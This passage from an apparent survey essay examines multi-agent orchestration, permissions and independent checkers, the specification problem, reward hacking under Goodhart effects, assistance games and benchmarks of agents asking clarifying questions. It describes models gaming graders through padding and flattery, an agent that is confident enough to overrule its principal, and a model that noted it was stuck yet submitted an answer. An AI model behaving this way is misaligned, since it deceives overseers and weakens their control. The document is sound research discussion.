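The premise about handoffs has a mathematical version. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare one model that holds the whole record of a task with a system that answers from messages passed between agents. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full record and $M$ the messages. The agents write their messages from the record, so $M$ can carry information about $Y$ only if $C$ already contains it. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives:

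$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

To get from information to mistakes, Tran and Kiela define $P_e(X)$ as the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach if it saw only $X$. Take any method of answering from the messages. A model with the full record can write the same messages itself and apply the same method, which gives it the same error rate. It may also have a better method available. Therefore:

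$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

Suppose 40 percent of travellers to Lyon arrive after midnight and need a hotel with a night desk, while the other 60 percent need the cheaper hotel without one. If the agent that books trains reports only "arriving by train on Thursday", the agent that books hotels does best by always choosing the cheaper hotel, which leaves 40 percent of travellers locked out. A single agent that did both jobs would have the arrival time in its record and could get every booking right.

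But the two agents could also get every booking right if the message included the arrival time. The inequality shows that a handoff cannot add information about the answer, which is weaker than the premise that every handoff loses some. It allows a message to leave out irrelevant details without losing any information about the answer.

The proof also assumes an ideal predictor. $P_e$ is the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve, however much work that takes. The number 8,051 fully determines its smallest prime factor, so a note that reads "83" adds no information about it, but the note saves the reader the work of finding the factor. Tran and Kiela address this by giving both systems the same budget of thinking tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces as it reasons. A single model with the whole budget can, in principle, work out whatever a teammate would have told it.

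The argument holds only as long as the model makes full use of a record that keeps getting longer, and real models sometimes don't. If the model effectively works from a degraded record $\tilde{C}$, then $I(Y;\tilde{C})$ may be smaller than $I(Y;M)$. Tran and Kiela tested this with questions that require four linked facts. On undamaged text, the lone model generally matched or beat the teams. When the researchers replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, it was still ahead of a pipeline of workers passing notes, but at 70 percent the pipeline was clearly better. Both systems seem to have read the same damaged text, in which case the pipeline had no extra information and must have made better use of the text. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is probably closer to what fills up a real agent's record, narrowed the lone model's lead but didn't eliminate it.

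Scaling may remove a model's poor use of a long record, so this exception could shrink as models improve. A difference in access won't shrink in the same way. The proof requires $M$ to be something the lone model could have written from its own record. If a teammate can query a database that the lone model cannot reach, the messages may contain something new. Tran and Kiela leave tools and safety constraints out of their study, and *PACE* (2026) lists several situations where a team can get around the bound, including tasks that require separate contexts, outside tools running in parallel, or code running in an isolated environment.

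### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

Alignment researchers were debating single agents and their alternatives well before language models could do much. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as one agent with its own goals. It proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems with bounded tasks that together could do everything such an agent could, including developing new services. Engineers already built systems this way. For example, a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler argued that putting every ability in one agent would not simplify the system, because the agent would need the same internal machinery and nobody could test its parts separately.

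Separate components also allow for outside reviewers and "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both help only if they are independent of the system they examine. Other writers had argued that several superintelligent agents with the same knowledge and objectives would in effect be one agent. Drexler wanted diverse systems so that they could check one another.

Drexler did not think this made AI safe. Anyone with such services could use them to build the single powerful agent, and he expected somebody to do so unless others prevented it. A collection of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

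*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues for agents in response to an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which shows the driver a good route, whereas an agent would carry out the plan itself. Gwern replied that people want to reach their destination and would rather not drive. Human review is also slow. If it takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed.

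Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern added the condition that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Drexler's services can include agents. Gwern was right that people would not settle for advice, and by late 2026 they hand whole jobs to coding agents. But that doesn't mean one agent should do everything or have unlimited authority. An agent can book a hotel, for example, with a spending limit of €300.

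Drexler wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* in January 2026 that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central. This describes many products fairly, but their components are often copies of one general model with different instructions. The 2019 report predicted specialised systems, and relied on the differences between them to make independent checks possible.

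Gwern's argument that an agent can act as a tool has the same form as Tran and Kiela's proof. In both, the more capable option can imitate the less capable one, so at its best it can't do worse. This reasoning is convincing when only the output matters, as with a plan that is equally good whether a separate planner or the agent wrote it, but less convincing when it matters who did the work.

### What orchestration is for

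Orchestration has at least five uses. It can make up for weak memory or planning, run work in parallel, bring in missing information, check results independently, or control what an agent is allowed to do. The premise that orchestration exists because models fail is true of only some of these uses.

The argument clearly holds for memory and planning. Lee recalls that in 2023, when models could read only short texts, engineers built elaborate software to find relevant passages and feed them in. A model that can search files and keep its own notes needs much less of this. More recently, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team had cut the agent's standing instructions by 80 percent for its newest models but kept the full version for older ones.

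Even if this argument is right, models may still need some help if people respond to better models by giving them longer jobs. McAteer points out that an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step job only about 36 percent of the time, assuming that one mistake ruins the job. At 99 percent per step, the figure rises to 82 percent, but for a 100-step job it falls to 37 percent. Any particular planner or memory system would be temporary, but engineers might keep building new ones for jobs at the limit of what models can do.

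People run work in parallel mostly to save time, not to make up for a model's failures. If a job consists of five one-hour searches, one brilliant researcher needs five hours, while five ordinary ones need one. A faster model shortens both times without changing the ratio. The saving is smaller when some steps depend on others. If two hours of a ten-hour job have to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it in less than two hours. Parallel work also tends to use more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic's multi-agent research system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Part of the system's advantage came from the inability of models at the time to use that many tokens well in a single context. Better models would remove that part of the advantage, but parallel work would still save time.

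Missing information needs a similar distinction. Software that fetches information makes up for a failure if the agent could have found it but didn't think to look. If the agent has no access to the information, more skill at reading won't help. Sometimes people want agents to be kept from each other's information. A buyer and a seller who each have an agent negotiating for them would not agree to replace the two with one model that knows both the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest. That model would lose no information in handoffs, but each client wants their limit kept from the other side.

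The premise is only partly true of independent checking. The principal cares how many errors get through, which is the worker's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker misses. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of jobs and the checker misses a fifth of those, so 2 percent of jobs go out wrong. A better model makes serious mistakes in only 2 percent of jobs. If those are all misreadings that the checker shares, the checker misses every one, and 2 percent of jobs still go out wrong.

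Those numbers are invented, and a stronger checker may well catch subtle misreadings too. But the numbers illustrate why a checker built from the same model can help little. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that a team that included a policy adviser built from the same model did not measurably reduce wrongful database changes. This is a reason to prefer a lone model to a team of its copies, but equally a reason to find a checker that differs from the model, such as a test, another company's model or a person.

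Checks also give other people a reason to believe the result. Shareholders want an outside auditor even when the bookkeeper is excellent, because they can't see how good the bookkeeper is. Similarly, a model may review its own work very well, but the principal has no independent evidence that it did.

For permissions, approvals and records, the premise is mostly false, because the principal keeps the right to decide however skilled the agent is. McAteer expects models to absorb much else, but makes an exception here for this reason: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." If the agent alone decides what it may do, the principal is relying on the agent's good behaviour.

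Lee raises the serious objection that an external barrier covers only the cases its designers thought of, and a sufficiently capable agent will eventually come across one they missed. Lee therefore thinks lasting safety has to come from training good behaviour into the model. Insofar as permissions guard against bad behaviour, they do make up for a failure, and people could reasonably relax some of them for a model that had earned their trust. But scaling is aimed at skill, which is different from trustworthiness. Lee still recommends tight permissions for agents in everyday use.

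Claude Code has moved in this direction without giving up outside control. The agent has shorter instructions and people make far fewer decisions than before, but the agent still doesn't approve its own actions. Users used to approve them one at a time. Cat Wu, also on the team, told Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic now uses an automatic mode, in which a second model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. If the user has written "don't push", meaning "don't upload code to the shared repository", the second model can stop an attempt to do so. Another system can insert passwords for outside services when the agent needs them, so the agent can use the services without having access to the passwords.

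### When a model directs its own copies

A model might also do the orchestration itself and still work with other agents. In 2025 the instructions for Anthropic's research system fixed roles such as a "citations subagent" and set how many agents to start. Epoch AI predicted that such rules would fade as companies trained models to decide when to start copies of themselves, how to divide a task and how to resolve conflicts. It compared these rules with the old trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which training had made unnecessary. By July 2026, Claude could write the detailed instructions for many subagents and coordinate their work, Shihipar told Willison.

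This outcome fits Sutton's lesson because the model learns how to coordinate instead of following an office-like structure designed by an engineer. It also explains how Brown can argue against scaffolds and still be interested in groups of agents, both discussed in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Brown objects to people designing the structure by hand.

The agents still exchange messages, and information can still be lost in them. The coordinating model now writes requests in ordinary language, which its copies have to interpret. If the user asked for a minimal change to a database and the coordinator's message omits the word "minimal", the copy that does the work doesn't receive that constraint. A good coordinator can easily reduce this risk by passing on the original request in full. Making the copies independent of one another is harder, since they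 are likely to share any misreading the coordinator started with.

Spending limits and other permissions become harder to apply when an agent works through copies of itself. Suppose the traveller to Lyon authorises €300 for a hotel, and the agent sends three copies to look in three neighbourhoods. Each copy finds a room for €280 and books it, because the price is within the limit. The traveller has three rooms and a bill for €840. A capable coordinator would probably have foreseen this and made the booking itself. A payment system that applied the €300 limit to all the copies together would have stopped the second booking even if the coordinator had not foreseen the problem.

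## Theory: why understanding intent may not be enough

A capable coordinator would probably have understood that the traveller to Lyon wanted one hotel room, not three, but it would also have had to act on that understanding. An AI system can correctly understand what someone meant and still do something else, because training gave it a different objective or because it lost track of the instruction while working. Better understanding helps only when the failure came from misunderstanding the request.

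### Wishes and genies

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised the problem for machines that understood nothing. He imagined a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned people who use such machines to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

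The warning applies only when the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. An off switch doesn't remove the danger, because the operator also has to find out in time that something is wrong. Wiener compared operators to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save their mother from a burning building but can't give the device instructions in English, so they specify a large distance between the mother and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each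 added condition excludes only one disaster. A human rescuer wouldn't need such conditions because blowing up the building would never occur to them.

Rob Bensinger argued in 2013 that an intelligent machine could know what its owner meant and still not act on it, which he summarized as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A program pursues the objective its programmers gave it, and later working out that they meant something else doesn't change that objective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group associated with Bensinger, often compared this with contraception. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

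### Barnett's argument and the replies

Developers don't build a language model by writing out a list of goals, and the model takes instructions in English. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this weakens half of the older worry. On Barnett's reading, MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard both to produce a usable function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to get an AI system to pursue whatever that function scores highly. By 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to OpenAI's GPT-4 and get a sensible verdict on it, so the first task looked easier than MIRI had suggested.

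Barnett was careful not to say that MIRI had predicted advanced AI would fail to understand people. A system might understand human values but give false answers about them, or none, so a judgment that people can read and use is worth more than understanding alone. As evidence of what MIRI had expected, Barnett cited a 2017 talk by its researcher Nate Soares, who discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Barnett didn't expect near-future models to fail dramatically at such a task, and a present-day agent would almost certainly stop pouring.

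Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the post that the argument had never been about prediction. Because human wishes are complicated, it is hard to get them into a system's preferences, and the system's ability to predict them doesn't put them there. A good salesperson, for example, may predict a customer's wishes in detail and use the prediction to sell the customer something they will regret.

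Another participant observed that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, yet nobody thinks the telephone solved the problem. This comparison somewhat understates how useful a model could be, because a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks the context, while an agent could consult a model that has the whole record at every step. Others asked how anyone could tell that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, given that it acts on them most of the time.

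Vojta Kovarik's comment is probably the most useful, because it describes what would count as evidence. Kovarik granted that current language models care about people's preferences, but considered it an open question whether more powerful systems would still care if they also had other objectives, met unfamiliar situations, or came under far stronger optimisation. One thing that would change Kovarik's mind is a model that users can't talk into ignoring its guardrails, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

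Barnett seems right that models can supply a good verdict on ordinary requests. But a system that gives the right verdict when asked doesn't necessarily apply it when acting. In the security experiment described earlier, nearly all the models could explain a check that none of their programs contained. Nothing suggests that those models had a rival goal.

### How the specification problem returns in training

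If understanding intent doesn't guarantee good behavior, developers have to train for it. They describe how a model should behave, sometimes in a long document called a constitution. People or other models grade the model's answers against this description, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The description is a specification that, like any text, leaves some things open, and the grade is a proxy for what the description's writers meant.

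The proxy is easiest to see in a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, a judging model sets $s_k$ to 1 if an answer meets criterion $k$ and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives three points for stating the dose, two for listing side effects and one for suggesting a doctor's visit. An answer that does all three gets full marks, even if it also contains a dangerous sentence that no criterion covers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. They attribute this reversal to similar omissions from the rubric.

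A little algebra shows what to expect when the proxy is imperfect but unbiased. Let $V$ be an answer's true value to the principal and $X$ the grader's error, so that the score is $U = V + X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average true value of answers that score $u$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u = \frac{u}{2}$$

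Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of a high score. An answer that scores 2 is worth 1, and an answer that scores 6 is worth 3. The value rises, but the gap between score and value also grows, from 1 to 3.

The same thing happens when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 10 answers, the winner scores about 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1. With 10,000, it scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7. The larger search finds a better answer, but the score overstates its value by about 2.7 instead of 1.1.

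Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If it were the only effect, they point out, true value would always rise with the score. A better grader would also make each score more reliable. If the error's variance fell to a quarter, an answer scoring $u$ would be worth $0.8u$ instead of $0.5u$. Scaling can therefore help both by improving the model's ability to find higher-scoring answers and by improving the grader.

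But Gao and colleagues saw value fall. In place of human judges, they used a fixed reward model, a program that scores answers, and trained against an imperfect copy of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true reward first rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the trained and original models, then declined. Simple independent noise can't explain the decline.

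Systematic bias in a judge's scores can train a model to give worse answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and its examples include biases toward long answers and flattery. These errors are not independent of an answer's true value. Once an answer is complete, padding raises its score but makes it worse, so a model trained hard enough on the score will eventually pad.

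### When errors have heavy tails

Even independent errors can cancel the gains if a few of them are enormous. For example, a grader might be perfect except for a bug that adds 10 points to a random one in 10,000 answers, regardless of quality. The top-scoring answer out of 100 will almost never have triggered the bug, and its quality averages about 2.5. Out of 100,000 answers, about ten trigger the bug and outscore all the others. The winner is then only the best of those ten, and its quality averages about 1.5, which is worse than the result from a thousandth as many answers.

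If there is one bug of a fixed size, further search would eventually find excellent answers that also trigger it. That recovery may not happen if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. There is then always a rarer and bigger error to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than value's, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average value back to where it was with no selection. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without bound.

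Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. They hope that a model kept close to its starting point can't exploit the grader much. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed error can defeat this penalty as well. A model could behave almost exactly as before, except that one answer in a million scores 100 million. The average score would rise by about 100, but the principal would be no better off. The divergence can be tiny because, under heavy tails, the original model also produced such answers occasionally.

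There isn't much sign of this in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A deliberate search for text that would fool one of the models found only small gains. A rubric score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail either. But capping rewards has a drawback, since a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

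Kwa and colleagues themselves think the decline that Gao and colleagues saw occurred because the grader's errors depended on the answer's true quality, not because the errors were heavy-tailed. They add that the errors needn't favour bad answers to cause such a decline. If errors average zero at every level of quality but are much larger for mediocre answers, mediocre answers will get the highest scores. For current models, then, a grader's ordinary biases look like a more pressing worry than rare, gigantic errors.

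### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Another response is to stop treating the proxy as the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley developed this idea in two forms. In *inverse reward design*, the system treats the reward it receives as a choice that a designer made with certain situations in mind. Let $R^*$ be what the designer really wants, $\tilde{R}$ the reward they wrote down and $M$ the setting they imagined. Bayes' rule then gives:

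$$P(R^* \mid \tilde{R}, M) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*, M)\,P(R^*)$$

The designer of the box-moving robot, for example, had an empty room in mind. A designer who cares about vases and one who doesn't would have written the same reward for that room, so the absence of vases from the reward is no evidence that they don't matter. The robot has to rely on what it already knows about people and vases, and it has a reason to go round the vase or ask. The method still needs an assumption about how designers choose rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply it.

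In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one payoff, which is whatever the person values, but the machine is unsure what that is. It turns out that such a machine benefits from letting the person stop it. Suppose an agent has drafted an email to a supplier. It estimates a 70 percent chance that sending the email is worth 10 to its principal and a 30 percent chance that it would cost 20. Sending it at once is worth 1 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the agent shows the draft to a principal who knows which case holds, the good email goes out and the bad one doesn't, which is worth 7. In general, with $V$ now the value of the action:

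$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[V], 0)$$

This goes further than the earlier rule for when to ask a question. An agent of this kind learns something about what the principal wants from a veto, so it has no reason to resist correction.

The incentive to defer weakens as the agent becomes more confident. At 99 percent confidence, sending the email is worth 9.7 and showing the draft first is worth 9.9, so showing it is no longer worthwhile if the delay subtracts 0.5. The incentive also weakens if the principal sometimes approves a bad email or blocks a good one. At 70 percent confidence, the agent still does better by deferring unless the principal is wrong more than 46 percent of the time, but at 99 percent confidence that threshold falls to about 2 percent. Many busy people make mistakes more often than that, which would give a confident agent a reason to overrule them.

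That is fine if the confidence is justified. MIRI's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that it may not be. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The system is uncertain only about the colour, and may well ask people about it. But it gives no weight to the possibility that they don't want paperclips, so an objection to the paperclips can't change its plan. A wider range of starting possibilities would help, though somebody still has to make sure the right one is among them.

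The calculation also assumes that the agent's payoff is the same as the principal's. If training has instead taught a model to pursue a grader's score, the model will be uncertain about what the grader rewards, and it will ask questions only as often as the grader rewards them.

### Reasons, and smaller jobs

Developers can explain a rule as well as state it, and a more capable model should be able to make better use of the explanation. If developers explain that the rule "don't delete user data" exists to protect customers from losing things they can't get back, the model can infer that the thumbnails are safe to clear and that a customer may have their own data erased. But the model also has to interpret the explanation, and it can repeat a reason without that reason affecting what it does. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on reasons changes a model's behavior.

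Safety may also require less than Yudkowsky's burning building suggests. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motives that matter most are those that make a system reject options for "rogue behavior". A system could have these motives without sharing people's long-term aims, and they needn't resemble human motives much. An agent can refuse to disable its own monitoring without having a complete human morality, but it does need to recognise every dangerous option it meets.

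Giving an AI system smaller tasks is another way to reduce the burden. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that completes bounded tasks with bounded resources and can question its user before and during the work. Being able to ask questions helps only if the system notices when a situation is ambiguous, and an agent that is confident in the wrong interpretation won't notice.

### Confirmation and authority

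The discussion so far treats the principal only as a source of information, which implies that a model could stop asking once it predicted their answers well enough. There are two arguments that it should still ask.

One reason understanding intent may not be enough is that only the principal can confirm that a specification is right. Other people can show that it is wrong by finding a contradiction or a case that would horrify whoever wrote it, but a specification that passes every such test may still differ from what the principal wants. If the principal hasn't made up their mind, they are deciding what they want when they confirm the specification.

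Confirmation is useful only if the principal knows what they are confirming. Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine, for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that people who are asked what a self-driving car should do answer "collision avoidance". They have many other preferences, and a car designed only to avoid collisions would drive too slowly. Someone who approves "avoid collisions" has therefore confirmed very little of what they want, and would learn more from watching the car crawl through a junction.

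The other argument is that being good at a task doesn't entitle an agent to decide how far the task extends. A surgeon may predict better than the patient which operation the patient would choose, but still needs the patient's consent. An accountant who is right that a client should sell some shares still can't sell them without asking. In both cases, the patient or client can object to the act even if it turns out well, because the decision was theirs.

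The argument has limits, since authority can be delegated. A client can give an accountant discretion to trade, and doctors treat unconscious patients without waiting for consent. A principal could let an agent decide its own scope within some boundary, and might sensibly widen that boundary as the agent proves reliable. The agent's skill is a good reason to grant this authority, but the principal still has to grant it and must be able to revoke it.

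Power may shift to the more skilled party without anyone granting it. Wiener compared this to ancient Rome, where a clever enslaved Greek philosopher must often have ended up directing a less intelligent master. A principal who approves everything because the agent is usually right keeps formal authority but exercises very little of it.

### What each side predicts

If models overstep limits mostly because they misread or forget instructions, they should do so less as they improve, even if their alignment training stays the same. Those that still overstep should tend to misstate the limit when asked about it afterwards. If following intent is a separate problem from understanding it, some strong models will state the limit correctly and break it anyway. An experiment has to test both whether a model understands the limit and whether it follows it, because a broken limit alone is consistent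 with either explanation.

The two sides also predict different results from training a model harder against a fixed grader. If the grader's errors are mostly independent noise, judges who never see its scores should still find that the answers keep improving, though by less than the scores suggest. If the errors are systematic, those judges should see quality level off and then fall. On either view, a stronger grader would probably delay any fall, so a delay wouldn't do much to show which side is right.

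Training a model on reasons should help most in situations unlike the training examples. If the model improves only on cases that resemble its training, it has probably learned the cases rather than the reasons. Another test is to remove permission limits enforced outside the model. Those who expect scaling to be enough predict that this will do less harm with each generation of models, while their opponents expect that the limits will still be needed to stop some serious violations.

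The authority argument implies nothing about error rates. An experimenter could have an agent guess correctly without asking, then find out whether the principal minds. If most people didn't mind, that would be a good reason to offer broader delegation, but those who did would still be entitled to refuse it.

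## Experiments with incomplete requests

Testing whether an agent guesses correctly is easier than testing whether the user minds not being asked. Most experimenters start with a task whose instructions are complete enough for capable models to succeed, then remove some of the information. They run the agent with the full instructions, with the incomplete instructions, and with the incomplete instructions plus a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model usually plays the user, with access to the original instructions, and supplies a missing detail when the agent asks for it.

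If $s_{\text{full}}$, $s_{\text{cut}}$ and $s_{\text{ask}}$ are the success rates in these conditions, the share of the loss that questions recover is:

$$\frac{s_{\text{ask}} - s_{\text{cut}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{cut}}}$$

Opus 4.5's rates, mentioned earlier, were 100, 47 and 78 percent, so questions recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points it lost, or about 58 percent.

### What a missing detail costs

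Those rates come from *LHAW*, which made 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks in February 2026. It removed four kinds of information: the goal (what to produce), constraints (such as a threshold or a date range), inputs (which file or database to use) and context (such as jargon or a company's own rules).

Some deleted details are easy to infer from the rest of the request. One task asked for each employee's total earnings, calculated from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The researchers deleted the request for the calculation, but the instructions still called for a spreadsheet with a column headed "Total Earnings". To find out which deletions mattered, the researchers had agents attempt each shortened task several times. They kept a mix of tasks that the agents failed every time, some of the time, or never.

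The table gives the average success rate across models, in percent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Details removed | With questions | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 96 | 44 | 73 | 56 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66 | 30 | 37 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91 | 73 | 79 | 33 |

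Only the MCP-Atlas row compares each cut task with its own original. In the other two rows, several cut versions can come from one task, so their recovered shares are approximate.

Even the MCP-Atlas figures are biased. The researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once, which guaranteed those models 100 percent on the full version. Sonnet 4.5, which was not used in the selection, scored 87 percent. The other three would probably have missed a few tasks on a second run, so part of their apparent loss on the incomplete versions is due to chance.

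Counting the best of three attempts, by contrast, overstates how often the agent would satisfy a user. Suppose a missing detail has two equally likely values and the agent guesses afresh each time. At least one of its three guesses will be right seven times out of eight, but a user who gets only one attempt will get the right value half the time.

The results also depended on the kind of detail that was missing. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved 41 percent of tasks with a missing input when it couldn't ask questions, and 84 percent when it could. With missing context, it solved 92 percent whether or not it could ask. There were few such tasks, but the result fits the idea that models fill in widely shared background well and have more trouble with facts that only the user has, such as which file to open.

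Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model from the same developer, both without questions (47 percent against 39) and with them (78 against 71). Asking raised their scores by similar amounts, 31 and 32 points. On the software tasks, readiness to ask mattered more than skill. With full instructions, Sonnet 4.5 scored 96 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 88. When the instructions were incomplete, Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11 percent of its attempts, and its score stayed at 79 percent whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of its attempts, and being able to ask raised its score from 69 percent to 91.

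### Asking too much and too little

GPT-5.2 asked many questions to achieve those gains. In *LHAW*, a judging model found needless questions in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that contained any question. The most common fault across all models was bundling several questions into one, which the judging model found in nearly all of those GPT-5.2 attempts.

Google's models, by contrast, were more likely to ask too little. The judge thought Gemini 3 Flash had done so in 31 percent of its attempts with questions and Gemini 3 Pro in 27 percent, compared with 21 to 25 percent for the other models. These percentages probably understate the difference, because they leave out every attempt in which the model asked nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the software tasks.

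How often a model asks questions depends partly on its instructions. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and should rarely be disturbed. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. It also recovered less when it asked fewer questions, gaining 17 points of partial credit instead of 26. So a model that rarely asks may still be able to tell when something is missing.

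Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to find and penalized needless questions. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". In other tasks, two requirements contradict each other. Most of the gaps become apparent only after work has started. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11 percent when it had only the task description.

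Their score, Ask-F1, combines *precision* $P$, the share of questions that address a real gap, with *recall* $R$, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four out of five gaps has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with four questions has an Ask-F1 of 89 percent.

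In April 2026, none of the four models tested did well when they had to ask for missing information. Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks with full information, but only 39 percent when it had to ask. On the programming tasks it fell from 69 to 9 percent, and 9 percent was the highest score of the four models. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 percent on the database tasks and from 67 to 1 percent on the programming tasks.

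These falls are large in large part because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 14 percent of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on about 36 percent of tasks, which is close to Opus 4.6's actual 39 percent. Recall is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often a model notices that it should ask.

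GPT-5.4 was a little better than the slightly older GPT-5.3-Codex at asking for missing information, though with full information both completed 86 percent of the database tasks and 67 percent of the programming tasks. When information was missing, GPT-5.4 resolved 23 percent of the gaps in the database tasks and 27 percent in the programming tasks, compared with 14 and 24 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

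Noticing a gap also doesn't always lead to a question. Trinh and colleagues used a judging model to classify the failed attempts, and it attributed some of Opus 4.6's failures to poor alignment with the user's request. In 45 percent of those, Opus 4.6 had written in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models seem to have improved considerably. In Scale Labs' HiL-Bench rankings, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. All three scores are higher than both the best Ask-F1 and the best pass rate from April for agents that had to ask, so the comparison holds whichever of the two the rankings report. This is the clearest sign so far that the problem shrinks from one generation of models to the next, although developers may also have trained for it directly. GPT-6 Astra leads another Scale Labs ranking of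 coding agents but is 14 points behind Muse Wonder here, so asking well doesn't simply track coding skill.

### When an answer comes too late

An agent can ask a good question too late, after it has built most of the wrong thing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing detail in 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, without waiting for a question. The detail arrived at one of five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through the expected number of steps. Because the agents couldn't ask anything, the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, separately from a model's skill at asking.

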